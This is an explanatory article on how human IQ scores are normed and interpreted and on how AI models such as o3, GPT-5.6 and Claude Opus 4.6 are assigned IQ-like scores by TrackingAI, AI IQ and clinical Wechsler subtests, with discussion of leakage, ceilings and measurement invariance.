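# IQ scores and the human range as reference points for artificial general intelligence

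## What an IQ score is

An intelligence quotient (IQ) score shows how a person ranks on a test of mental abilities among people of the same age, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Psychologists have built such tests for more than a century, and schools, clinics and courts rely on them. More recently, people have assigned IQs to AI models, or placed models above or below some group of humans, to draw conclusions about how near we are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on which people and which tasks to use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites one that takes a well-educated adult as the standard and another that grades depth on single tasks separately from breadth across tasks.

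### From raw score to IQ

A test-taker first earns a raw score, usually the number of items answered correctly. This score means little by itself, since forty correct answers may be a poor result on an easy test and an exceptional one on a hard test. The publisher therefore gives the test to a norm sample, a group of people whose results are used to interpret each raw score. Intelligence tests typically compare test-takers with people of the same country and age, according to *Bayesian Gaussian distributional regression models for more efficient norm estimation*.

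Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe the conversion. The test maker ranks the raw scores within an age group and turns each rank into a percentile, the percentage of the group that did worse. The next step is to find the point on a normal curve (the symmetrical bell curve of statistics) below which that same percentage of cases lies. This point, written z, is a distance from the mean in standard deviations, and the score is

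IQ = 100 + 15z

A thirty-year-old who scores higher than 84% of people her age is one standard deviation above the mean, so z is 1 and her IQ is 115. The shares in the following table come from the normal curve alone.

| IQ | z | Share of people | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −3 | 0.13% below | about 1 in 740 |
| 70 | −2 | 2.3% below | about 1 in 44 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% below, 50% above | 1 in 2 |
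| 130 | +2 | 2.3% above | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | +3 | 0.13% above | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | +4 | 0.003% above | about 1 in 31,600 |

The word "quotient" is left over from an older method. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence test with Théodore Simon in France, expressed a child's result as a mental age, the age at which that result would be average. Wilhelm Stern then divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. The quotient doesn't work for adults because mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18, as *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) points out. A forty-year-old with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 40. The American psychologist David Wechsler instead based scores on his tests on distance from the norm sample's mean, as in the formula above.

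Because an IQ score compares a person with their own age group, the same performance can earn very different scores at different ages. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) took 1,660 adults from the norm sample of the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), the leading clinical test for adults in the United States, and scored them all on the norms for ages 25 to 34. People aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8. On the norms for their own age they average about 100, because the publisher sets the norms that way. A psychologist would use the norms for her own age to judge whether an 88-year-old has declined more than her peers, and the younger norms to see how she would fare against thirty-year-olds.

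An IQ score also depends on when the test's norms were collected. Americans' performance on these tests has risen by roughly three IQ points per decade for about a century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Old norms therefore give scores that are too high. At three points per decade, the previous Wechsler edition (WAIS-IV), with norms from 2007 and 2008, would overstate a person's IQ by about five points today. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the scores of 186 people who had taken both editions, half in each order, and found a slower rise of 1.2 points per decade, or about two points between the two editions. A second group of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same rate. The samples are small and practice may have affected the second sitting, so the exact rate is uncertain. At either rate, the same performance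 earns a lower score when the publisher introduces new norms.

### Why 15 points is not a fixed amount of ability

The test maker observes only the order of the people who took the test. The distances between them come from the normal curve applied when the test is scored. Raw scores often have a different shape. Lenhard and colleagues note that most test scales allow a limited number of possible results, which can skew the distribution or cluster people at one end. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* shows the distribution of scores on a timed task of joining numbered circles, before and after conversion. The conversion sets the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15.

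If the top 1% of the population doubled in ability, by whatever measure of ability is used, and nobody's rank changed, every IQ score would stay the same once the publisher updated the test's norms.

Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, applies the point to research claims that training raises intelligence. He writes that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. The first moves a person past about 79 in every 1,000 people of her age, the second past about 6. Someone with an IQ of 130 is also not "30% smarter" than someone with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero from which to count percentages.

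Psychologists disagree about whether IQ scores form an ordinal or an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as the usual example. A mineral's number shows which others it can scratch, but equal steps on the scale do not represent equal differences in hardness. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps do represent equal differences. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* holds that IQ scores are ordinal at best. On an interval scale, a given number of IQ points would have to represent the same difference in ability everywhere, and choosing a convenient mean and standard deviation does not ensure that. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), a page from a company that sells tests, cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen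 for the view that IQ works as an interval scale. Haier uses the word "interval" but then says that the scores only estimate relative rank.

Equal differences in IQ score would represent equal differences in ability if ability itself followed a normal curve. Test makers usually assume that it does, but people's ranks cannot confirm this, since any ranking fits a bell curve equally well. According to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Binet knew that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence but thought it was as good as a measure for practical purposes. That may be right for sorting schoolchildren, but it is a much less safe assumption when comparing the difference in ability between scores of 100 and 160 with the difference between 100 and 130.

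### How test makers choose items

According to Anderson, test makers select items in two stages. They first measure each item's difficulty by the proportion of people who answer it correctly, then keep the items on which success correlates with success on the others.

Both stages leave little room for very easy items. In a group of 100 people, an item that 50 people pass separates each of them from each of the 50 who fail, which makes 2,500 pairs. An item that 99 people pass separates 99 pairs, and one that everybody passes separates none. An item that everybody passes also cannot correlate with other items, because its results do not vary. Test makers include some easy items to tell the lowest scorers apart, but they have no reason to include many.

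IQ tests therefore barely sample the abilities that nearly all people share. Almost every adult can follow a conversation in their first language, recognise a friend from an unusual angle, cross a cluttered room and guess why a child is crying. Nearly everyone would get full marks on a test of these abilities at the ordinary level. Anderson's own theory attributes some of these abilities to mental "modules", some present from birth. He thinks these modules have little influence on schoolchildren's intellectual development unless one is damaged.

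*Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* describes an old division of psychology into an experimental tradition, which looks for processes common to everyone, and a correlational tradition, which studies differences between people. IQ belongs to the correlational tradition. A task that works well for one tradition can fail in the other. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, examined why robust experimental tasks do not produce reliable individual differences. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they dependably slow down. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that when people vary little, the average effect is easy to detect, but the same lack of variation makes it hard to rank them.

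In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe psychological tests as instruments calibrated to a defined human population. The choice of items, the scoring and the interpretation all depend on how people in that population responded. Test makers leave out items that no adult fails, but this doesn't show that those tasks are easy for anything other than a human adult.

### Norm samples, floors and ceilings

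The WAIS-5 norm sample consists of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, a figure that the test's publisher, Pearson, also gives in *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). Winter and colleagues report that the sample has 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70 onwards, with sex, ethnicity, education and region in proportion to the US census. The sample is large and careful by the standards of the field, but with 1 person in 740 beyond three standard deviations at each end, one would expect only about three of the 2,020 to score below 55 and three above 145.

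The problem is worse than this because test-takers are compared only with others in their age band. Four bands of 180 people would be expected to contain about one person above 145. A publisher would need about sixteen norm samples of the present size to expect one person above 160. If rank alone determined the score, the best of 180 people would receive an IQ of about 142, and anything higher would have to come from a curve the publisher fitted to the other results.

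Wechsler tests have used fitted curves to set norms since the revised adult scale of 1981. For that edition, the test makers calculated the mean and standard deviation of raw scores in each age group, modelled how the two change with age, and derived norms by assuming that raw scores at each age are normally distributed. Later methods allow for skewed distributions, but the norms are still weakest for very high and very low scores. Lenhard and colleagues, who have developed a rival method, fitted curves of this type to real data on reading and vocabulary and found systematic deviations at the top and bottom. They also ran a simulation that drew samples of 50 to 1,000 people per age group and checked the resulting norms against 10,000 people per group. The methods differed most for tests that were too easy or too hard and for people far from the average.

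The publisher also excluded people with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric disorders and neurological conditions from the WAIS-5 norm sample, a limitation Winter and colleagues mention in their work on ageing. Based on the normal curve, three people in the sample should score below 55, but because of these exclusions there may well be fewer.

Every test also has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it can give. If someone answers every item correctly, nobody can tell from her score whether she could have answered harder ones. *Comparing Intellectual and Memory Abilities of Older Autistic Adults* reports that scores on the core subtests of the WAIS-IV run from 1 to 19, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so they stop three standard deviations from the mean in both directions. The test's composite index scores run from 50 to 150. Short tests also give few distinct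 scores. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* uses a simulated test of 31 items, which has 32 possible raw scores and therefore at most 32 different IQs at any one age. Near the ends of such a test, one lucky guess can change the resulting IQ by several points.

Measurement error also affects scores in the middle of the range. The WAIS-5 full-scale IQ has an average reliability of 0.97, meaning that 97% of the variation in scores does not come from error. The standard error of measurement is therefore 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or 2.6 points, which gives a 95% range of about five points either side of the score. When 201 people took the test twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.93. Using 0.93 as the reliability widens the range to nearly eight points either side. Haier says the standard error is often larger for high scores than for low ones.

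These figures assume that the subtests stay the same. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* compared overall IQ scores that the same person can get from different selections of subtests within one test. The average gap ranged from 3.7 points (fourteen subtests versus seven) to 8.1 points (ten versus two). The largest gap for any one person, 39 points, involved a two-subtest score, so it is better evidence about very short tests than about full ones. But a reader told only that someone has an "IQ of 120" cannot tell which kind of test produced the score.

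### The general factor and the hierarchy of abilities

Combining scores for vocabulary, puzzles and memory for digits into one number makes sense only if those scores are correlated, as they are in people. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, so a person who does better than average on one will probably do better than average on the rest. He proposed a single general factor, which he called *g*, to explain the pattern.

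A common way to extract the general factor is to compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Krakauer says it typically explains 40 to 60% of that variation. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Ten unrelated tests would give 10%, ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46%, and reaching 60% takes a correlation of about 0.56. So one component captures roughly half of the variation in a battery of tests, and the rest consists of more specific strengths and weaknesses together with error.

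The *g* factor is fairly stable across test batteries. Krakauer cites work in which *g* factors from independently constructed batteries correlated above 0.95. But how much of the variation in scores *g* explains depends on the people tested. Anderson reports that he and a colleague divided 181 children aged eight to twelve by IQ and found that abilities were more distinct from one another in the higher-scoring group, as his theory had predicted.

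John Carroll's survey of studies of this kind arranged mental abilities in three levels, which became the basis of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems on the spot) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) are in the middle, and *g*, the general factor, is at the top. The five main indexes of the WAIS-5 (verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed) correspond to broad abilities. The full-scale IQ draws on seven subtests spread across these indexes. It estimates *g* but is not identical to it, since some subtests reflect *g* more strongly than others.

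Two people can have the same full-scale IQ but different scores on the abilities it combines. In the ageing study, people aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8 overall when scored against the norms for young adults, but they averaged 91.7 in verbal comprehension and 73.2 in processing speed, a gap of more than a standard deviation.

### What IQ predicts, and what *g* might be

In people, IQ scores predict more than other test results, though less than their reputation suggests. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, pooled studies that had followed people over time and found correlations of about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.2 with income. The long-standing estimate for job performance was 0.51 (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the figure to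 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had over-corrected their data. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for. IQ therefore accounts for almost a third of the variance in education, about a tenth in job performance on the newer estimate, and about 4% in income. These relationships are strong for psychology, but they leave most of the differences between workers unexplained.

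Researchers still dispute why *g* appears. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity in the mind or brain that causes it. Few researchers doubt that psychometric *g* exists. Spearman suggested that psychological *g* is a kind of mental energy, and Jensen suggested processing speed or neural efficiency. Others think that no such capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory holds that each test draws on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Process overlap theory also explains the correlations by shared processes. The mutualist account holds that abilities that begin separately help each other grow during childhood and so become correlated. Anderson thinks that most specialists now accept *g* as real, but he objects that a theory derived only from test scores merely describes them.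 He uses other evidence, such as the correlation of around 0.5 between IQ and the time a person needs to see which of two lines is longer. He concludes that processing speed underlies differences in IQ, while the growth of mental control underlies the rise in mental age. If he is right, a child and an adult with the same raw score need not be alike in ability. Positive correlations between tests don't show which account is right, because all of them predict such correlations. If one capacity drives performance on every test, success on a few tests is good evidence about the others wherever that capacity is present. But if the correlations come from the particular way human abilities overlap and develop, that inference holds for people and needs separate support for anything else.

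## How an AI model is given an IQ score

There is no standard way to measure the IQ of an AI model. Some people give models a puzzle test written for humans. Others convert a model's results on AI benchmarks (sets of tasks for comparing models) into an estimated IQ, or administer parts of the clinical tests that psychologists use. All of these methods produce scores on a scale with a mean of 100, but the tasks and the calculation behind a score of 130 differ between methods.

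### TrackingAI and the Mensa Norway test

Many of the scores in the news come from TrackingAI, a website that the journalist Maxim Lott runs. It uses an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on IQ tests. The test has 35 visual puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. In a typical puzzle, the shapes in a grid follow a rule, and the test-taker picks the missing shape. Each correct answer earns one point, there is no penalty for wrong answers, and the result is an IQ between 85 and 145.

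According to Mensa Norway's *IQ testing*, its home test is for practice, and people who want to join take a separate test under controlled conditions. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had exceeded the threshold for entry to Mensa, but the score came from the practice test.

In *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott (2024) reports that he first gave models this kind of test as images, and they all failed. He noticed that GPT-4 sometimes used correct logic but got the answer wrong because it had misread the picture. To separate bad reasoning from bad vision, he described each puzzle in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which converts to an IQ of 85.

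These descriptions remove part of the task. Someone looking at a grid of shapes has to notice which features matter, such as the number of dots or the direction of a line, but the writer of a description has already picked out the features to mention. The test's norms also come from people who took the picture version, so nobody knows how many puzzles an average person would solve from the descriptions alone.

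TrackingAI now uses both versions. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) reports that text models receive the descriptions and models with vision receive the original images. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI can repeat the question up to ten times, and it scores the most recent answer. CryptoSlate adds that each published score is an average over the seven latest runs. However, in CryptoSlate's account of the prompts, the models choose between options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Those options would suit an opinion survey better than a pattern puzzle with one right answer, so the passage probably describes a different questionnaire. The rule about ten attempts appears in the same passage and may have come from that questionnaire too.

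The main scores since 2024 are below. The o1 score comes from the newsletter *What's brewing in AI*, the April 2026 scores from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026), and the July 2026 scores from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). The offline test is a second set of puzzles that TrackingAI has not published.

| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
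| March 2024 | GPT-4 (words) | 85 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | 120 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode (words) | 145 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (images) | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | 136 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |

### How much one puzzle is worth

The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 solved 25 of 35 puzzles. It received an IQ of 120, while GPT-4 solved 13 and received an IQ of 85. The 12 additional puzzles therefore added 35 IQ points, or about 2.9 points each. At this rate, the difference between 130 and 145 is about five puzzles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 in April 2026, one or two puzzles behind the two leaders.

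Mensa Norway reports no score below 85. Lott extended the scale downwards at 3 points per puzzle and calculated that random guessing would give an IQ of 63.5. This fits a test with six answer options, where a guesser would average 5.8 correct answers, about seven fewer than GPT-4's 13, and so score 21.5 points lower. Voronoi (2025) ranked models by their TrackingAI scores in June 2025 and put the image versions of GPT-4o and Grok-3 Think at the bottom, with 63 and 60, about the same as random guessing.

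Scores have also exceeded the test's upper limit of 145. In April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported an IQ of 150 without explaining how this was possible. TrackingAI most likely extended the scale upwards, as Lott had extended it downwards. o1 scored 120, and ten more correct answers at 3 points each would give exactly 150. If so, GPT-5.4 Pro solved all 35 puzzles, for which a person would receive 145. The highest score in Ekonomim's table from the same month is 145, possibly because TrackingAI had since applied the limit or because later runs had lowered the average.

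CryptoSlate also reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than 99.96% of all people. That percentage comes from the normal curve for an IQ of 150, not from people who took this test, since none of them can score 150 on it. Test makers who want to rank people that high have to write much harder questions. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, a collection on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes the Mega Test, on which 10 correct answers out of 48 correspond to an IQ of 133. The collection also records that more than 150 members of high-IQ societies tried the Mega Test's questions before a magazine printed them. Those people are a very unusual sample, but the test has 38 harder questions for anyone above 133, while the Mensa Norway test has none left for a model that solves all 35 of its questions.

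### Words and images

Eight models appear twice in the April 2026 table, once for each version of the puzzles.

| Model | Words | Images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 | +72 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 | +6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 | −9 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 | −12 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 | −27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 | −31 |
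| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 | −48 |

The median difference between a model's scores on the verbal and visual versions of the puzzles is about 20 points, more than a standard deviation. Six of the eight models scored higher on the verbal version. By the usual interpretation of IQ scores, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks in the top 2 or 3% of people on the verbal version and in the bottom 12% on the visual one.

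GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 is stranger. On Lott's extended scale it corresponds to nine correct answers, about three more than random guessing would give. Yet the same model got a top score of 145 with images, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 133 with words, so weak reasoning is an unlikely cause. Refusals, unfinished answers or answers that the scoring program could not read would also produce a low score, and any of them seems more plausible. A reader who sees only the 145 or only the 73 will get a false idea of how the model did.

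The gap between models' scores on text and image versions of the test has narrowed. In June 2025 the top ten models in Voronoi's ranking were all text versions. By April 2026 a model working from images shared first place, and in July 2026 ETtoday reported that the image versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, the same as the text versions. Poor vision therefore explains many of the low scores from 2024 and 2025, and some from 2026, but AI models no longer generally have this weakness on this kind of puzzle.

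### Leaked puzzles and the offline test

The Mensa Norway puzzles are on the open internet, so a model's training data may include them and discussions of their answers. A model that has learned an answer this way earns the same point as one that works it out. TrackingAI made the offline test to deal with this. CryptoSlate describes the test as 100 pattern-recognition questions designed to avoid anything that might have appeared in training data.

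Models did worse on the offline test. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 offline, GPT-4o scored 95 and 64, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 106 and 97. The public test's answers may have leaked, or the offline puzzles may be harder in a way the conversion to IQ does not fully allow for. If the puzzles are harder, all models should lose roughly the same number of points, but the losses ranged from 9 to 31. Chance could account for some of this spread. Giving both tests to a group of people who had seen neither could settle the matter. If their average IQ was the same on both, the conversion would be sound and leaks would be the better explanation. CryptoSlate criticises TrackingAI for a lack of transparency about how it converts raw scores, so outsiders cannot check the conversion.

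Leaks cannot easily explain the rise in offline scores since then. The best offline result rose from o3's 116 to 136 in fifteen months, and ETtoday reports that GPT-5.6 was the first model to exceed 130. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* put Grok-4 in second place with 126 in late 2025. That score is probably from the offline ranking, because it is below o3's earlier public score.

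Even unpublished questions are not completely secret, because TrackingAI has to send them to a company to test a model that runs on that company's servers. Models can also get better at a type of puzzle by training on many similar ones. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge that their precautions do not rule out indirect exposure or familiarity with the format.

Several versions of GPT-5.6 received exactly 136 in July, which raises a further doubt. They may all have reached the test's ceiling, although they could also have failed the same few puzzles. Money.bg (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 130 offline and only 73 on the public test, a gap in the opposite direction from o3's. Since 73 is also GPT-5.4 Pro's score with words, Money.bg may have confused the two models, or the same technical problem may have affected both.

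iFeng's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) mentions an internet user who thought that for 99% of people this was already AGI. The article itself describes the test as a thin slice of intelligence that leaves out factual reliability, the use of tools and performance in real jobs. AGI would require far more than the one kind of task that the offline test covers. A score of 136 is good evidence that GPT-5.6 can solve pattern puzzles that most people cannot, and it rules out the claim that AI models can only solve such puzzles when the answers are online.

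### Time limits and repeated runs

Mensa Norway's time limit affects how a raw score should be interpreted. Some people get 25 puzzles right because they cannot solve the other ten, and others because they run out of time, but the conversion to IQ gives both groups the same score. TrackingAI's models have no comparable time limit, so a model's 30 correct answers are not equivalent to 30 from a person with 43 seconds per puzzle. People with unlimited time would probably solve more puzzles too, and the existing conversion would overstate their IQs. Giving models 25 minutes would not fix the problem, because a model's speed depends on the hardware it runs on.

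Averaging over seven runs reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 35 puzzles, independently of the others. Its raw score would have a standard deviation of √(35 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.4 puzzles, which is 7 IQ points at 3 points per puzzle. Averaging seven runs would reduce this to 2.7 points. The true figure is probably smaller, since a model tends to solve the same easy puzzles every time. Even so, a score can change by a point or two when the model hasn't, as o3's did when it went from 136 in April 2025 to 135 in June 2025.

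The average also doesn't show how consistent a model is, which matters to anyone relying on its answers. A model that solves the same 28 puzzles on every run would get the same IQ as one that solves a different 28 each time. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that directly tests whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. TrackingAI could publish the spread of its seven runs, but CryptoSlate found no standard deviations or confidence intervals alongside the scores.

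A psychologist does not average a person's scores over seven sittings of an IQ test, because people remember the questions and improve with practice. A model normally starts each run with no memory of the previous one, so repeating the test is a sensible way to measure it. Repeating a question only after a refusal is harder to defend, because a person who declines to answer a question gets no point for it.

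### AI IQ: benchmark results on an IQ scale

The website AI IQ, which attracted wide attention in May 2026, bases its scores on AI benchmarks rather than an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains that Ryan Shea, the engineer and investor who created the site, takes results from twelve benchmarks and sorts them into four groups.

| Dimension | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
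| Mathematical reasoning | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
| Academic reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

For each benchmark, Shea has drawn a curve that turns a raw score into an implied IQ. Each dimension then receives a score, and the overall figure is the plain average of the four:

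IQ = ¼ (IQ abstract + IQ mathematical + IQ programming + IQ academic)

In mid-May 2026, this method ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with a score of about 136, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 132 and by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 131 each. GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, scored about 75.

AI IQ has no norm sample for converting raw scores into IQs. The site calls its curves "hand-calibrated", and Shea set the points that tie them to human IQs by judging how difficult each benchmark is. VentureBeat notes that he shows the shape of each curve but has not published the underlying data or the exact transformations. For some benchmarks, a norm sample would be of little use. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and almost everyone in a representative sample of adults would score zero, so there would be no ranking to convert into IQs.

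Averaging four IQs does not give an IQ either, even if each of the four is correct. A person who scores 130 in each of four abilities is two standard deviations above the mean in each, but her overall IQ is higher than 130 because few people are that good at all four. If the abilities correlate at 0.5 in the population, the sum of the four standardized scores has a standard deviation of √(4 + 12 × 0.5), or 3.16. Her total of 8 is therefore 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 138. AI IQ's formula would give 130. Wechsler tests avoid this problem because the publisher compares a person's total with the totals of the norm sample.

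Critics of the site mostly object to the averaging because it hides how uneven a model's abilities are. A model with 150 in three dimensions and 94 in the fourth gets the same 136 as a model with 136 in all four, although they would be useful for different things. One account on X called the scores "nonsense" because AI is "far too jagged", meaning far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Another critic pointed out that GPT-5.5 failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. None of the four dimensions includes a similar test, so the failure doesn't affect the model's IQ. In *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, doubted that buyers can learn anything from the scores.

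In Shea's defence, the site describes IQ as a metaphor and does not claim to have measured a human IQ. Digital Today also says that the figure is not the result of an IQ test. The scoring is conservative, too. A model needs results in at least two dimensions to receive an IQ, and missing benchmarks lower its score, so a developer cannot improve a model's position by withholding bad results. However, a low score may only mean that nobody has run some of the benchmarks. Supporters say that one number is easier to follow than a dozen leaderboards, and VentureBeat agrees. That is a reasonable case for an index of AI progress, but a scale from 0 to 1,000 would work as well, and readers would be less likely to mistake a score such as 136 for a rank among people.

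Shea also lowers the ceiling of benchmarks that he considers easy or likely to have leaked into training data, so that a high result on them cannot raise a model's score much. This is sensible, but the size of the correction depends on his judgement. He makes similar choices for the site's separate "EQ" score for emotional intelligence. A Claude model judges one of its two components, so he subtracts 200 points from every Anthropic model's rating on that component. AI IQ uses results obtained under the time limits and numbers of repeated runs that each benchmark's testers chose, and these conditions may differ from one another and from those of a human IQ test.

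Benchmark ceilings are a growing problem for AI IQ, whose abstract dimension consists entirely of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% each on ARC-AGI-1, and at 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. Models this close to the maximum get an abstract IQ close to whatever value Shea assigned to a perfect score. In May, a critic replied to the site that "ARC AGI 3 disagrees", because models still did badly on that newer benchmark. That objection is weaker now that ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

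AI IQ and TrackingAI sometimes give similar figures. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 129 on AI IQ and 130 on TrackingAI's Mensa puzzles when they are given in words. This agreement is weak evidence that either number is right, because Shea drew his curves by hand and could choose ones that gave believable results. The same model also scores only 82 when the puzzles are given as images.

### Clinical tests

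Clinical IQ tests have the best human norms, and psychologists tried them early on with chatbots that are now several generations old. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving ChatGPT verbal subtests from the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. ChatGPT got the maximum score on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, and on Information, which tests general knowledge.

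ChatGPT also did very well on Vocabulary, where the scoring favours the way chatbots write. When asked what a gadget is, a person earns one point for giving an example, such as "my phone", and two for describing a small tool for a specific task. ChatGPT's long, detailed answers went beyond what the manual requires for full marks, but a person who answers in three words may understand the word just as well.

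In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2024) tested a range of models on the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They chose it because its population norms allow a direct comparison with people, both overall and on single abilities. Most models reached at least the 99.5th percentile in working memory (equivalent to an IQ of at least 139) and at least the 98th in verbal comprehension (at least 131). In perceptual reasoning, which covers visual puzzles, the models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and the 10th percentile (54 to 81).

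The gap between verbal and visual scores was therefore at least 50 points, compared with less than 20 between the oldest adults' best and worst abilities in the WAIS-5 ageing study. A simple average of the lowest verbal and memory figures with the visual range would give these models an IQ of 108 to 117, which is slightly above average for a person but doesn't match their verbal, memory or visual ability.

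Fewer Wechsler questions than Mensa questions circulate online, because Pearson sells the Wechsler tests only to qualified professionals. But a model can do well on the Vocabulary subtest without having seen it, because its training data contain dictionaries and many examples of each word in use. A model also has an advantage on working memory questions. A person has to remember a string of digits after the psychologist reads it out, while a language model still has the digits in its input when it answers.

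The clinical procedure is also designed for a person who is physically present and takes the test in a single sitting. In Block Design, for example, people arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern while the psychologist times them. A chatbot cannot do this, so a tester has to leave the subtest out or replace it with a task that has no norms. If a tester runs a subtest only once, nobody can tell how much the model's score would vary between runs.

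The weak visual scores of 2024 are out of date for the best models. On TrackingAI's offline puzzles, GPT-5.6 scores 136 with or without images. Those puzzles resemble only some of the WAIS-IV's perceptual subtests, so the score doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do on the others.

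## Whether the same score means the same thing in a person and a model

A test score is a good guide to a person's ability only if the test works the same way for her as for the norm sample. An able engineer who moved to an English-speaking country last year may do badly on a vocabulary test designed for native speakers. Psychologists say that such a test lacks measurement invariance, which means that it doesn't relate to the trait in the same way in both groups, so their scores can't be compared. They check for measurement invariance when they compare age groups or speakers of different languages, and a comparison between people and AI models needs the same check.

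### The item equation

Sühr and colleagues set out the usual model of how a trait produces an answer. A test-taker's score on item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's level of the trait. The intercept αᵢ is the average item score of someone whose trait level is zero, and the loading λᵢ is the rise in the item score when the trait rises by one unit. The last term, εᵢ, is noise. We can learn a lot about the trait from an item with a high loading and nothing from one with a loading of zero.

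The standard definition of measurement invariance, which William Meredith published in 1993, is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

A test is invariant if, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help to predict their scores. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings match, meaning that a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in expected scores in each group. Under metric invariance, a gap between two models means as much as an equal gap between two people. One still can't compare a model's score with a person's, because the intercepts, which are the expected scores at a fixed baseline level of the trait, may differ between the groups.

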